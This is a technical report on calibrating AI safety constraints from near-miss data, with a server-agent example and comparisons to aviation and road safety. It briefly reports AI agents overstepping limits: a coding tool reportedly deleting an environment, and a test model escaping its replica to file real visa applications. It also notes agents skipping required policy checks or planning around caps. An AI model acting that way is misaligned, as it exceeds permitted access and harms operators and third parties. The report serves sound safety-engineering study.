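# Using near-miss data to set how tight AI safety constraints should be

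## What a limit, a margin and a near miss are

A safety constraint on an AI system is a rule that blocks or changes some of the system's actions to prevent damage. Many constraints contain a number that someone has to choose, such as the maximum speed of a robot arm near people or the maximum share of a company's servers that a software agent may take out of service. The constraint never takes effect if this number is too lenient, and it interferes with ordinary work if the number is too strict.

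Near misses, occasions when a system came close to causing harm but did not, are one source of evidence for how tight a constraint should be. People in aviation and road safety have long recorded them because accidents are too rare to learn much from quickly. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, though not in every respect.

### The terms

The harm boundary is the point at which damage begins, such as when a collision or an outage occurs. The equipment and its surroundings determine where it lies. The limit is the threshold people set for a constraint to act. It normally lies short of the harm boundary because a protective device needs time to work.

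US nuclear regulation defines the harm boundary and the limit separately. *Technical specifications*, the rule on reactor licences in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each reactor to have "safety limits" on the variables that protect its physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. If a variable exceeds its safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down. The rule also requires automatic protective devices to be set so that they correct the problem before the variable passes the safety limit. In this report's terms, the device setting is a limit and the regulation's "safety limit" is roughly a harm boundary, though a cautious one, since a barrier can be strained without leaking.

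Tightness is how far short of the harm boundary people have placed the limit. Margin is the distance between what the system did and the harm boundary. Tightness is a property of the rule, while every action has its own margin, even an uneventful one. A near miss is an event with a small margin. What counts as small is a matter of definition, and it is often better not to choose a single cut-off but to use the near-miss distribution, which shows how often each degree of closeness occurs per task, per hour or per encounter.

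A real case shows all of these at once. On January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, and all 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The harm boundary was contact between aircraft. The limit was a ceiling: helicopters on that stretch of the river had to stay at or below 200 feet. In *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, worked out what the ceiling was worth. A helicopter flying at 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would have about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airplane descending normally towards runway 33. A crew could obey the limit and still have almost no margin. (The collision itself happened at about 300 feet, so the helicopter was also above its ceiling.)

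Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial operations. The investigators counted 15,214 cases in which an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other, and 85 in which they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These counts give two points on a near-miss distribution, about 16,000 events per million operations at the wider distance and about 90 per million at the narrower one. The period ended a month before the collision, so a count of midair collisions over those 39 months would have been zero. The NTSB's January 2026 findings, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, list among the causes the Federal Aviation Administration's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data.

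### An invented example: the server agent

This report uses an invented example throughout, in which an AI agent maintains a company's servers. The agent installs updates, restarts servers and replaces failing ones, and each job takes some servers offline for a while. If 40% of the servers are offline at once, the rest cannot carry the traffic and an outage begins, so 40% is the harm boundary. The limit is the largest share the agent may have offline at any moment, and the company has not yet chosen it.

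Before choosing a cap, the company's engineers run the agent on 20,000 tasks in a replica of the real system, with no cap enforced. For each task they log the peak, meaning the highest share of servers offline at any point. No task causes an outage.

| Position in the log | Peak share offline | Margin to the 40% boundary | Tasks with a higher peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3% | 37 points | about 10,000 |
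| 90th percentile | 7% | 33 points | about 2,000 |
| 98th percentile | 10% | 30 points | about 400 |

The example is realistic. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes how, on February 28, 2017, an employee of Amazon's cloud business mistyped one input to a maintenance command and removed many more servers than intended. Two subsystems of the S3 storage service needed a full restart, and S3 did not return to normal in that region for more than four hours. Amazon then changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and added a limit that blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity.

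A person made that mistake, but agents now do similar work. According to The Standard in Hong Kong, the Financial Times reported that a system at Amazon's cloud unit was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. It said engineers had let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and the tool chose to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon disputes this. It called the event brief and blamed user error in configuring access controls, not AI. But access controls are constraints on what an agent may do, so even in Amazon's version somebody had set a constraint wrongly.

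### Two ways for a limit to fail

An inert limit changes no action in the conditions observed. In the server example, any cap above the highest peak in the log, such as 40%, would be inert because no task reached it.

A behavior-shaping limit changes how the system does routine, harmless work. A cap of 3% would interfere with about half of all tasks, and the typical task in that half was nowhere near causing an outage. The agent would have to split its updates into smaller batches, take longer over them, or leave some undone. This would disrupt the company's work every day, mostly to prevent outages that were not going to happen.

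Both failures occur in ordinary server software. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications as many copies spread over many machines, lets administrators cap the share of copies that planned maintenance may take offline at once. According to Kubernetes' *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application*, if the cap is 0%, an attempt to empty a machine running one of the protected copies never completes. Even a cap that looks fairly strict, such as 30%, can have no effect on a particular application, because the software rounds up to whole copies. For an application with a single copy, 30% rounds up to one, so the cap permits 100% unavailability. The same documentation warns that the cap governs only voluntary removals, so a machine that breaks can still push the application below the intended minimum. Hardware faults likewise use up some of the server agent's 40%, outside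 the agent's control.

The workable aim is a limit that changes the system's rare dangerous actions and leaves its routine ones alone. No limit can prevent harm without affecting what the system does, because a constraint prevents harm only by changing an action.

The near-miss distribution helps here because it shows where routine work stops. In the server log, any cap between 10% and 40% would affect at most about 400 of the 20,000 tasks. The percentiles don't show which cap in that wide range is best, or whether those 400 tasks were dangerous. A task that peaked at 12% was unusual, but it still had 28 points of margin. Choosing a limit well therefore requires some estimate of how a task's rarity relates to its danger.

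An inert limit may still be useful. A cap that changed nothing in 20,000 tasks might act on the first really strange one, which is why the definition includes the words "in the conditions observed". But the log gives no evidence that the cap protects anything, so anyone who keeps it is relying on an argument about conditions outside the log.

### Why accidents alone cannot guide the choice

The most direct way to set a limit would be to try several and count the accidents under each. For any system worth deploying, though, the count will usually be zero, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

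Suppose each task independently has the same probability *p* of causing an outage. The chance of completing *n* tasks with no outage is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

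For the server log, the bound is 3/20,000, or 150 outages per million tasks. The engineers can rule out higher rates at the usual 95% confidence, but lower rates remain possible. If the true rate were 100 per million, they would still see no outages in 20,000 tasks about one time in seven. They would need about three million tasks without an outage to lower the bound to one per million.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public safety test suites for language models, which consist of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest suite reviewed, the bound is 0.14%. A model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in a thousand would pass one well-known suite of 313 prompts with no failures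 73% of the time. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computer networks, uses the rule for planning and calculates that showing that damage occurs in under 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs in each test condition.

Even these bounds hold only if the count of zero is reliable. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long before drawing conclusions from "no serious adverse effects". *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which includes an audit of AI developers' reports, points out that a published failure rate of 0% with no denominator or rounding convention does not establish that there were zero failures. Some of the published counts also cover repeated attempts at one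 task, which are not a substitute for independent trials. Likewise, 20,000 near-identical restarts in the server log would support a much weaker conclusion than 20,000 varied jobs. The bound of 150 per million describes the replica, so it applies to the real servers only as far as the replica resembles them.

Accident counts cannot rank the possible limits, because the log contains no outages. Caps of 10%, 20% and 35% would all have had a record of zero accidents.

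Near misses can, at least in principle, provide data when accidents are too rare. Road-safety researchers use them for this purpose. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) explains that it often takes several years to collect enough crashes for reliable statistics. Traffic conflicts, meaning situations in which road users will collide unless somebody changes their movement, are far more common, so researchers can collect them much faster. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. A single answer is either harmful or not, but the probability that a given prompt will produce a harmful answer is a continuous quantity, which researchers can measure even when the first answer is harmless.

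In the server example, the 20,000 peaks in the log measure how close the agent came to an outage, but an accident count records every one of them as zero. Calculating an outage rate from the peaks requires tail estimation, which extends the pattern of the near misses to events that nobody has yet seen. The result is only as reliable as the assumption that the pattern continues.

### A method from several fields

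No standard procedure exists for using near misses to set limits on AI systems, so the method has to be assembled from several fields. Air traffic regulators agree on an acceptable accident rate and work back to a distance, as they did when they halved the vertical separation between cruising aircraft. The tuning of cockpit collision alerts provides a way to weigh needless alarms against protection. Road safety provides tail estimation, safe reinforcement learning (the training of agents under safety constraints) provides budgets for risky behavior, and language-model evaluation provides forecasts of rare failures. Data are also scarce. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, are still urging those who deploy AI to make learning from near misses routine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts the formal reporting of accidents and near misses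 in aviation, healthcare and industry with AI incident databases, which are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive details such as an agent's written reasoning. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, have collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents. Of the 336 in which a generative system acted, 24% involved actual harm, but they caution that this share reflects how the records were collected, not the risk in deployment. Such a catalog also lacks a count of the tasks in which nothing happened, so nobody can derive a near-miss distribution from it. Aviation is further along, but the NTSB did not ask the Federal Aviation Administration to define a close encounter objectively and keep a public database of them until January 2026.

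## Choosing a measure of closeness to harm

Defining a close encounter requires choosing a quantity to record. That choice determines which events count as near misses, and every later calculation depends on it.

A usable measure must be continuous, so that it can distinguish a narrow escape from a minor lapse. It must have a value for every event, including routine ones, because the near-miss distribution has to cover those too. A given value must indicate roughly the same danger in different situations. The measure must also reach a known value when harm occurs, so that people can tell how far an event was from harm.

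The server agent's peak share of servers offline does well on most of these criteria. It rises one server at a time, every task has a peak, and an outage begins at 40%. It is weakest on comparability, because the 40% figure assumes constant traffic. If traffic halved at night, the company would need only 30% of its servers instead of 60%, and an outage would begin at 70% offline. A task that peaked at 12% would then be 30% of the way to an outage by day but only 17% at night.

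### Distance and time

Road-safety researchers have the longest experience with such measures. The best known is time to collision (TTC), which Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, credit to work by John Hayward in 1972. For one car following another, the formula is

TTC = Δs / Δv

where Δs is the gap between the cars and Δv is the speed at which it is closing. If a car travels at 20 metres per second, 18 metres behind a car doing 14, the gap closes at 6 metres per second and TTC is 3 seconds. They will collide in that time unless somebody changes speed or direction. At contact, TTC is zero.

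Time to collision (TTC) has no useful value for vehicles that are not on a collision course. Liu and colleagues use a two-dimensional version for junctions, which projects the outlines of two vehicles along their relative velocity. If the outlines would miss each other, TTC is infinite. Two cars that will miss each other by ten centimetres therefore get the same score as two that will miss by a kilometre.

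Post-encroachment time (PET) applies where paths cross. It is the time between the first road user leaving the shared area and the second one arriving. If a turning car clears a cyclist's path 1.5 seconds before the cyclist gets there, PET is 1.5 seconds. PET is calculated from observed times, so it needs no assumption about what would have happened next. But it can make a near miss look safer than it was, because a second driver who brakes hard arrives later, which increases PET.

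Minimum distance is the smallest separation between two vehicles during an encounter, or the minimum over time *t* of ‖x₁(t) − x₂(t)‖, where x₁ and x₂ are their positions. The NTSB's counts of close encounters near Washington used distances. Every pair of vehicles has a minimum distance, and it reaches zero at contact if measured between their surfaces. But it ignores speed, so it rates two cars parked side by side as closer to harm than two that miss each other by three metres on a motorway.

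None of these numbers carries over well from one situation to another. Two situations with the same TTC can require very different braking to avoid a crash. The required braking is Δv²/(2Δs), which in the example above is 36/36, or 1 metre per second squared. A gap of 60 metres closing at 20 metres per second also gives a TTC of 3 seconds, but the required braking is 400/120, or about 3.3 metres per second squared. Jiao and colleagues note that a TTC of 3 seconds can be dangerous on a highway and unremarkable for cars slowing down towards an urban junction. A PET of 2 seconds may be risky for cars but is fairly common among cyclists. *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, a 2003 Federal Highway Administration review, notes that a lower TTC indicates a more likely collision but not a more severe one, because TTC leaves out how fast the vehicles are travelling.

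### The worst margin along a trajectory

Control engineers often start from a margin function ℓ(x), which is positive when a system's state *x* is safe, zero at the harm boundary and negative beyond it. The score for a run is the smallest value ℓ reached during it. The margins in the server log are scores of this kind.

This score can miss danger that has not yet arrived. A system may be in a harmless state from which it can no longer avoid harm. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, deals with this through a value function V(x), the worst margin the system will reach from *x* if it acts as well as possible from then on. In discrete time steps,

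V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

where *u* is an action and f(x, u) is the state it leads to. If V is negative, no available action will prevent harm.

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a wall, and can brake at up to 5.5 metres per second squared. Its margin is 30 metres, but its value is about −6 metres because it needs 20²/(2 × 5.5), or about 36 metres, to stop. The server agent could get into a similar position by sending shutdown commands to 45% of the servers. A second later only 5% might be offline, but an outage would follow unless the agent could cancel the commands.

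However, V requires a model of how the system responds to each action, and calculating it takes a great deal of computation when the state has many variables. Nobody has such a model for most software agents, so the observed worst margin is more practical.

### Probabilities and shares

For a language model, the harm may be the text itself. The natural measure is then the probability that a given prompt will produce the harmful output, which Jones and colleagues used in their forecasts. A researcher can estimate this probability by running the same prompt many times and counting the harmful outputs. For one exact text, the researcher can also calculate it by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word fragment. Multiplying can measure probabilities far too small to observe by repetition, but it covers only one wording, and a harmful answer can usually be worded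 in many ways.

A score that gives the probability of a harmful output has no threshold at which harm starts. Harm becomes more likely as the score rises, and a prompt with a probability of 0.001 will produce the harmful output about once in a thousand tries. The score can still be compared across prompts, because every prompt has one and it means the same thing for all of them, although forecasters usually convert it to a logarithmic scale before using it.

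For agents, a convenient measure is the share of a resource or permission that the agent has used. An agent that has spent $950 of a $1,000 allowance is close to its limit, but how close it is to harm depends on how much the company can afford to lose. Dividing the amount used by the amount at which damage begins, rather than by the limit, gives a measure that reaches 1 at the harm boundary.

However, many permissions are all-or-nothing, such as permission to cancel a customer's booking. Developers can sometimes still construct a graded score, for instance from a learned measure of similarity to a known failure state, but the simplest approach is to record whether the agent took a required precaution.

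### IBM's study of skipped checks

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) took that approach with customer-service agents that can look up information and change records. It defines a near miss as a state-changing tool call that the agent made without the check the company's policy required, in a run that still ended correctly.

In their example, a customer asks to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The airline's policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final database is correct, and the run passes a benchmark that only compares databases.

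The detection method builds on ToolGuard, an earlier framework that uses a language model to turn written policies into checking code. For each state-changing call in a finished run, the method runs the relevant checking code with the same inputs. Whenever the code looks something up, the method searches earlier in the run for the same lookup or another that would have supplied the same information. If it finds neither, it records a near miss, even if the customer had stated the information.

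One author labelled about 400 runs by hand to test this, and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels perfectly. Search code written by GPT-5.1-Codex found every real near miss but raised many false alarms, giving apparent rates of 17% for one agent and 20% for the other. Anyone who copies the method would need a similar check by hand, because a faulty detector can more than double the apparent rate.

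The main experiment used 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of the public benchmark τ²-bench. Each of six models attempted every task four times, which gave 200 runs per model. GPT-4.1 simulated the customer.

| Model | Runs with a state-changing call | Near misses, share of those runs | Near misses, share of all runs | Policy violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% | 8.5% | 12.0% |
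| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 7.0% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% | 6.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% | 7.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% | 4.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The headline range of 8% to 17% covers only runs in which the agent changed something, since the others could not contain a near miss. Rabinovich and colleagues treat Qwen's figure with caution because that model often changed records unnecessarily. Agents skipped checks most often when changing a customer's flights, and the check they missed most was looking up the new flight's status. The researchers had added that lookup tool to the benchmark, so the rates may partly depend on how readily agents used an unfamiliar tool.

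The study found no clear relationship between a model's near-miss rate and its rate of policy violations. GPT-5-chat had the most near misses and the fewest violations. Six models are too few to settle much, and the definition of a near miss may also hide a relationship. A skipped check counts as a near miss if the customer's claim was true and may count as a violation if it was false, so the number of each depends partly on how the benchmark's tasks were written.

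A more basic problem for setting limits is that the measure is yes-or-no. It can count near misses but cannot rank them by how close they came to harm, so there is no trend to extrapolate to the point where harm begins. The company can still estimate a harm rate from the count if it knows from another source how often the skipped check would have failed. For example, if an agent skipped the date check in 10% of cancellations, and 2% of those customers had given a false date, about 0.2% of cancellations would be improper.

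### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

Near-miss data are informative about accidents only if near misses and accidents develop in much the same way. If they don't, a company could spend years reducing its near misses and then have an outage from a cause that was never recorded in its near-miss log.

The dispute goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American safety engineer who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* describes his conclusion that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. This became known as the accident triangle. Heinrich separately claimed that the causes of no-injury accidents are, on average, "identical with the predominant causes of major injuries".

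The evidence for the second claim was thin. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, points out that Heinrich assigned a single cause to each of 50,000 accidents, apparently alone and without testing whether others would choose the same ones. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book reversed the claim, stating that "different things cause severe injuries than the things that cause minor injuries". Heinrich had died in 1962, so the reversal came from his co-authors, Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos.

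Part of their case was that severe injuries had fallen less than minor ones over 40 years. Wright replies that we can't learn anything about causes from such ratios. When a driver tries to beat a train at a level crossing, the cause is the same whether the driver gets across or is killed, and the number of deaths depends on the train's speed and how many people are aboard.

Wright compared causes directly, using 240 events from one British railway company that had ended in injury, damage or a near miss. Only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between the groups: knowledge-based errors, training and procedures. She calls this qualified support for the idea that near misses and accidents share causes, but the support is fairly weak. With only 240 events spread over 21 types, the study could easily have missed real differences, and many of the near misses came from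 voluntary reports while the accidents had formal investigations.

A much larger study, Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), tested whether minor events predict deaths, using data from more than 25,000 US mines from 2000 to 2012. Each additional reportable event without injury was associated with 8% higher odds of a fatal accident at that mine the following year. The increase fell to 2% after they controlled for hours worked and for injuries of other kinds. Most of the raw association was therefore not specific to near misses, and much of it probably arose because bigger mines have more incidents of every kind.

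The 2% is still informative because those events could have killed someone, whereas ordinary injuries probably couldn't have. They include roof falls, gas ignitions and failures of hoisting equipment, which mines have to report even if nobody is hurt. With the same controls, ordinary injuries, including those that kept people off work for days, no longer predicted deaths at all. Wright reports a similar pattern at chemical plants, where injuries that kept people off work showed little or no correlation with leaks of dangerous material. At one Dutch plant, almost all such injuries happened during activities like walking around and using the stairs.

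### Do traffic conflicts predict crashes?

The strongest evidence against the idea that near misses and accidents share causes comes from road traffic. In *The Heterogeneity Principle*, Knipling and af Wåhlberg reanalysed the 100-Car study, in which American researchers used cameras and sensors in cars to record ordinary driving. Single-vehicle events made up 54% of the 69 crashes but only 8% of the 761 near-crashes. Causes also vary with severity. By one estimate they cite, drivers were drowsy in 3% of crashes without injury, 8% of those with injury and 15% of fatal ones. They conclude that researchers should assume causes differ unless shown otherwise.

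Some of this mismatch comes from the definition of a near-crash. In its report on the study, NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, defined one as an event that requires a "rapid, evasive maneuver", which a sleeping driver can't make. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes and 66% of crashes, according to figures from VTTI, Virginia Tech's transportation institute. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. A log that depends on someone noticing the danger will undercount the cases in which nobody does. TTC and minimum distance are less affected because they don't require a reaction. For an AI agent, the equivalent mistake would be to log only the occasions when the agent or a supervisor stepped in.

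Even with a better definition, near misses have to predict accidents better than simpler data do. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* summarises a test at 83 urban junctions. Simulated conflicts, or near misses, explained 41% of the variation in crashes between junctions, while models based on traffic volume explained 68%. The comparison was somewhat biased against conflicts, since the simulation covered only the morning peak and produced too few conflicts between crossing vehicles, but it is still a good reason to compare any near-miss measure with a plain measure of workload, such as traffic volume.

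More realistic simulation seems to help. Liu and colleagues simulated five junctions in Leeds with a model trained on recorded driving, then extrapolated from the simulated conflicts to crashes. Their predictions fell within the 95% interval around the real crash rate at all five junctions, or at three when they pooled the repeated simulations. Predictions from a conventional rule-based simulator fell outside the interval at all five. The intervals were wide; at a junction that averaged one crash a year, any prediction from 0.21 to 2.92 counted as correct. Even so, the simulated conflicts were far more useful than the simulated crashes, which implied 47,304 crashes a year at a junction that had about 2.7.

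*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (July 2026) rated 2,000 near-crashes by severity and compared them with real crashes. It found near-crashes useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity, but left extreme crashes to future work, and extreme events are usually the ones a safety limit is meant to prevent.

### Separate causes and changing contexts

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Heinrich's, that people can learn about accidents from near misses of the same kind. Andrew Hale, a safety researcher whose work Wright discusses, proposed replacing the single triangle with a separate one for each type of event. Each triangle would contain only the minor events that could have developed into the serious one.

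For the server agent, the peak share of servers offline is therefore evidence only about outages from lost capacity. An agent that deleted a production database might have no servers offline until customers began to complain. The engineers would need a second measure for deletions, perhaps the number of independent copies of the data that remained, with harm occurring when none were left. Splitting the log this way leaves fewer near misses as evidence about each type of harm.

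Even with separate measures, one value can mean different things in different settings. Jiao and colleagues address this by measuring how unusual an encounter's closeness is for its context, such as the speeds involved. Let F(s) be the share of encounters in the same context that come closer than distance *s*. The chance that *n* such encounters would all stay at least that far apart is (1 − F(s))ⁿ. They score an encounter at distance *s* by the largest *n* for which this chance is at least one half. If only one encounter in a thousand comes closer, the score is about 693. They trained the measure on lane changes on German highways and tested it on near-crashes from the 100-Car study, where it gave effective collision warnings despite the change of country and road type.

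The score makes encounters easier to compare, but it measures rarity, and an encounter can be rare without being dangerous. It also has no finite value at contact, because the curve that Jiao and colleagues fit to the distances assigns a probability of zero to a distance of zero. The curve can therefore rank encounters but cannot by itself supply a crash rate. Where people know what moves the harm boundary, they can adjust for context and keep a fixed endpoint. For example, the server engineers could divide each peak by the share of servers the company could spare at that moment, so that an outage would begin at 1 both day and night.

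## Collecting a log that the constraint itself does not distort

Even a good measure of closeness gives misleading data if a constraint was already in force during logging. Suppose the company had run its server agent under a 10% cap from the start. In about 400 of the 20,000 tasks, the agent would have tried to go further, but the cap would have held it at 10%. One engineer might conclude from the log that the agent never comes within 30 points of an outage, so the cap is unnecessary. Another might conclude that the cap had prevented 400 outages. Neither conclusion follows, because the log does not show how far the agent would have gone in those tasks without the cap.

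The cap can also distort data from tasks it never interrupted. An agent that has hit the cap before may start working in batches of 8%, which lowers peaks throughout the log. The log then shows how the agent behaves under that cap, and engineers can't use it to predict how the agent would behave under another.

### Leaving the limit unenforced

The most direct remedy is to keep a log without enforcing the limit. The software computes the limit for every action and records whether it would have intervened, but lets the action go ahead. The original 20,000-task log is of this kind. Because it contains the actual peaks, the engineers can count how many tasks any cap would have affected without choosing candidate caps in advance.

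The drawback is that the agent may do something dangerous while the constraint is off. A looser backstop can reduce this risk. If a 30% cap stays in force, every peak below 30% remains undistorted and the company still has 10 points of protection. If using only the looser cap on every task is still too risky, the engineers can leave the tighter cap unenforced on a random sample of tasks. The sample has to be random because people who choose tasks by hand will tend to choose safe ones.

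Running the agent in a replica avoids the problem only if the agent can't reach anything outside it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. A replica therefore needs its own barrier, which should stay enforced even when the limit under study is not.

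### Replaying events with and without the constraint

Aviation researchers faced the same problem with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and alerts the pilot to climb or descend when the estimated time to closest approach falls below a threshold, typically 25 to 30 seconds. Once airliners carry it, recordings of their flights show only what happened after the pilots heard the alert.

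*Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7* (Chludzinski, 1999) reports how a research center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dealt with this problem. The Federal Aviation Administration's technical center simulated about two million encounters between pairs of aircraft, based largely on tracks that radar sites had recorded before TCAS existed. For each encounter geometry, the simulation showed what would have happened without TCAS, which the researchers called the "planned encounter", and then what happened with it.

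The researchers compared the vertical separation at the closest point with and without TCAS, and counted anything up to 100 feet as a near mid-air collision. TCAS had failed to resolve a near collision if it occurred in both cases, and had induced it if it occurred only with TCAS. International guidelines set a goal of resolving 90 of every 100 near collisions while inducing no more than two.

A log recorded only with TCAS active would mix the near collisions that TCAS failed to prevent with the ones it caused. In one common class of encounter, the two aircraft did not plan to cross in altitude. When one of them had an older version of TCAS and the other had none, 0.76% of runs ended in a near collision, and TCAS had caused 97% of those near collisions.

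The comparison also detects smaller losses of margin. If one aircraft would have passed 500 feet below the other, and TCAS instead sent it 400 feet above, the encounter lost 100 feet of separation without becoming a near collision. Measuring such losses helped the Lincoln researchers find a fault in a new feature that let TCAS reverse its instruction partway through an encounter. Many reversals greatly reduced separation, and most encounters with repeated reversals ended in a near collision. The designers then revised the feature and allowed only one reversal per encounter.

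These percentages are not accident forecasts. Drumm (1996) explains in *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 6.04a* that simulations in the previous round of tests deliberately timed maneuvers to create the worst situations for TCAS. This kind of replay shows how a constraint affects a given event, which also helps with tuning alerts, but estimates of how often such events occur must come from data on ordinary traffic.

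Replay is harder for an AI agent because the agent can respond to an intervention in many ways. The engineers can tell from the log that a 10% cap would have interrupted a task that peaked at 12%, but not what the agent would have done next. It might have waited for some servers to return, or it might have switched to a kind of machine that the cap does not count, in which case the cap would have created a new danger. To find out, the engineers would have to rerun the task in the replica several times with the cap on and several times with it off, since the same agent may do the same job differently each time.

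### Treating stopped events as censored data

Sometimes the only available log was collected with the constraint active. The engineers should then record each stopped task as having a peak of at least 10%, not exactly 10%. Statisticians call such a value censored. Survival times are censored in the same way when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive.

Let F(x) be the probability that a task's peak is no higher than *x*, and f(x) the corresponding density. When the engineers fit a curve to the log, a task that finished normally with a peak of *x* contributes f(x) to the likelihood. A task that the cap stopped at *c* contributes 1 − F(c), the probability that a task's peak exceeds *c*.

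The effect can be large. Assume, for illustration, that the amount by which peaks exceed 7% follows an exponential distribution, so that each further point reduces the number of tasks by the same proportion. Under a 10% cap, 1,600 tasks finish between 7% and 10%, on average 1.11 points above 7%. Another 400 stop at the cap, 3 points above 7%. The best estimate of the mean excess, μ, is the total excess divided by the number of tasks that finished normally:

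μ = (1,600 × 1.11 + 400 × 3) / 1,600 ≈ 1.86 points

| Treatment of the 400 stopped tasks | Estimated mean excess over 7% | Tasks expected above 15% without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Censored at 10% | 1.86 points | 27 |
| Recorded as exactly 10% | 1.49 points | 9 |
| Left out | 1.11 points | 1 |

Simply deleting the interrupted tasks, which may look like tidy data cleaning, would make the agent appear far safer than it is.

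The correction assumes that the stopped tasks would have continued like any others that reach 10%. That is reasonable for a fixed cap, but not for a human supervisor who steps in when a task looks dangerous, because those tasks would probably have gone further than most. The correction also fails if the agent has learned to plan around the cap, because the affected tasks are then never interrupted and can't be identified. And with no observations above 10%, the estimate of 27 depends entirely on the assumed curve. An unenforced log is better whenever the company can collect one.

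### What each entry needs

The log needs an entry for every task, including the uneventful ones.

| Field | In the server log | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | One entry per task, with its duration | The engineers can count near misses but can't calculate a rate |
| Context | Traffic, and the share of servers the company could spare | A 12% peak at night looks as dangerous as one by day |
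| Version | Model, instructions and tools | A change in the agent looks like chance |
| Limit in force | The cap, and whether the software enforced it | Logs from different caps get mixed together |
| Peak closeness | Highest share of servers offline | The engineers can't rank the near misses |
| Intervention | The action blocked, and what the agent did next | Censored peaks look like complete ones |

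A log should include each change to a model's standing instructions and other settings, with its date, because the model's name is not enough to identify the version. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that for the typical kind of misbehavior by OpenAI's models in ChatGPT, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it did between that model and its successor. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions and settings during that time may be part of the reason.

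### When fifty close moments are one event

Suppose a task keeps about 10% of the servers offline for an hour, and the offline share crosses the 10% line 50 times as individual servers restart. A log that checks the share every second could show 50 near misses, but there was only one, with one cause.

Counting all 50 close moments from one task inflates the near-miss rate and makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. If 20 tasks each produce 50 close moments, the total is 1,000. The random error in a count of 1,000 independent events is about √1,000, which is 3% of the count. But only 20 of these events are independent, so the error is actually about √20, which is 22% of 20.

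The server engineers can solve this by keeping one peak per task. A system that runs continuously has no tasks to divide the log, so its engineers need a rule for when one event ends. Engineers commonly start a new event only after the measure has stayed below a chosen level for a set time, such as 30 minutes, and keep the highest value from each event. This waiting time should be long enough that a single disturbance rarely produces two events. If waiting times of ten minutes and two hours produce very different results, the analysis depends too much on the rule.

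Separate tasks can share a cause too. If a faulty script pushes 30 tasks past 10% in one afternoon, all 30 count toward the rate per task, but they provide little more evidence than one task would about how often such faults occur. The engineers should therefore calculate the uncertainty from the number of separate causes, or at least separate days. Lincoln Laboratory did something similar when it looked for faults in TCAS. It took 639 simulated near collisions in which both pilots followed their instructions and sorted them into 30 groups by the aircraft's paths and the instructions given.

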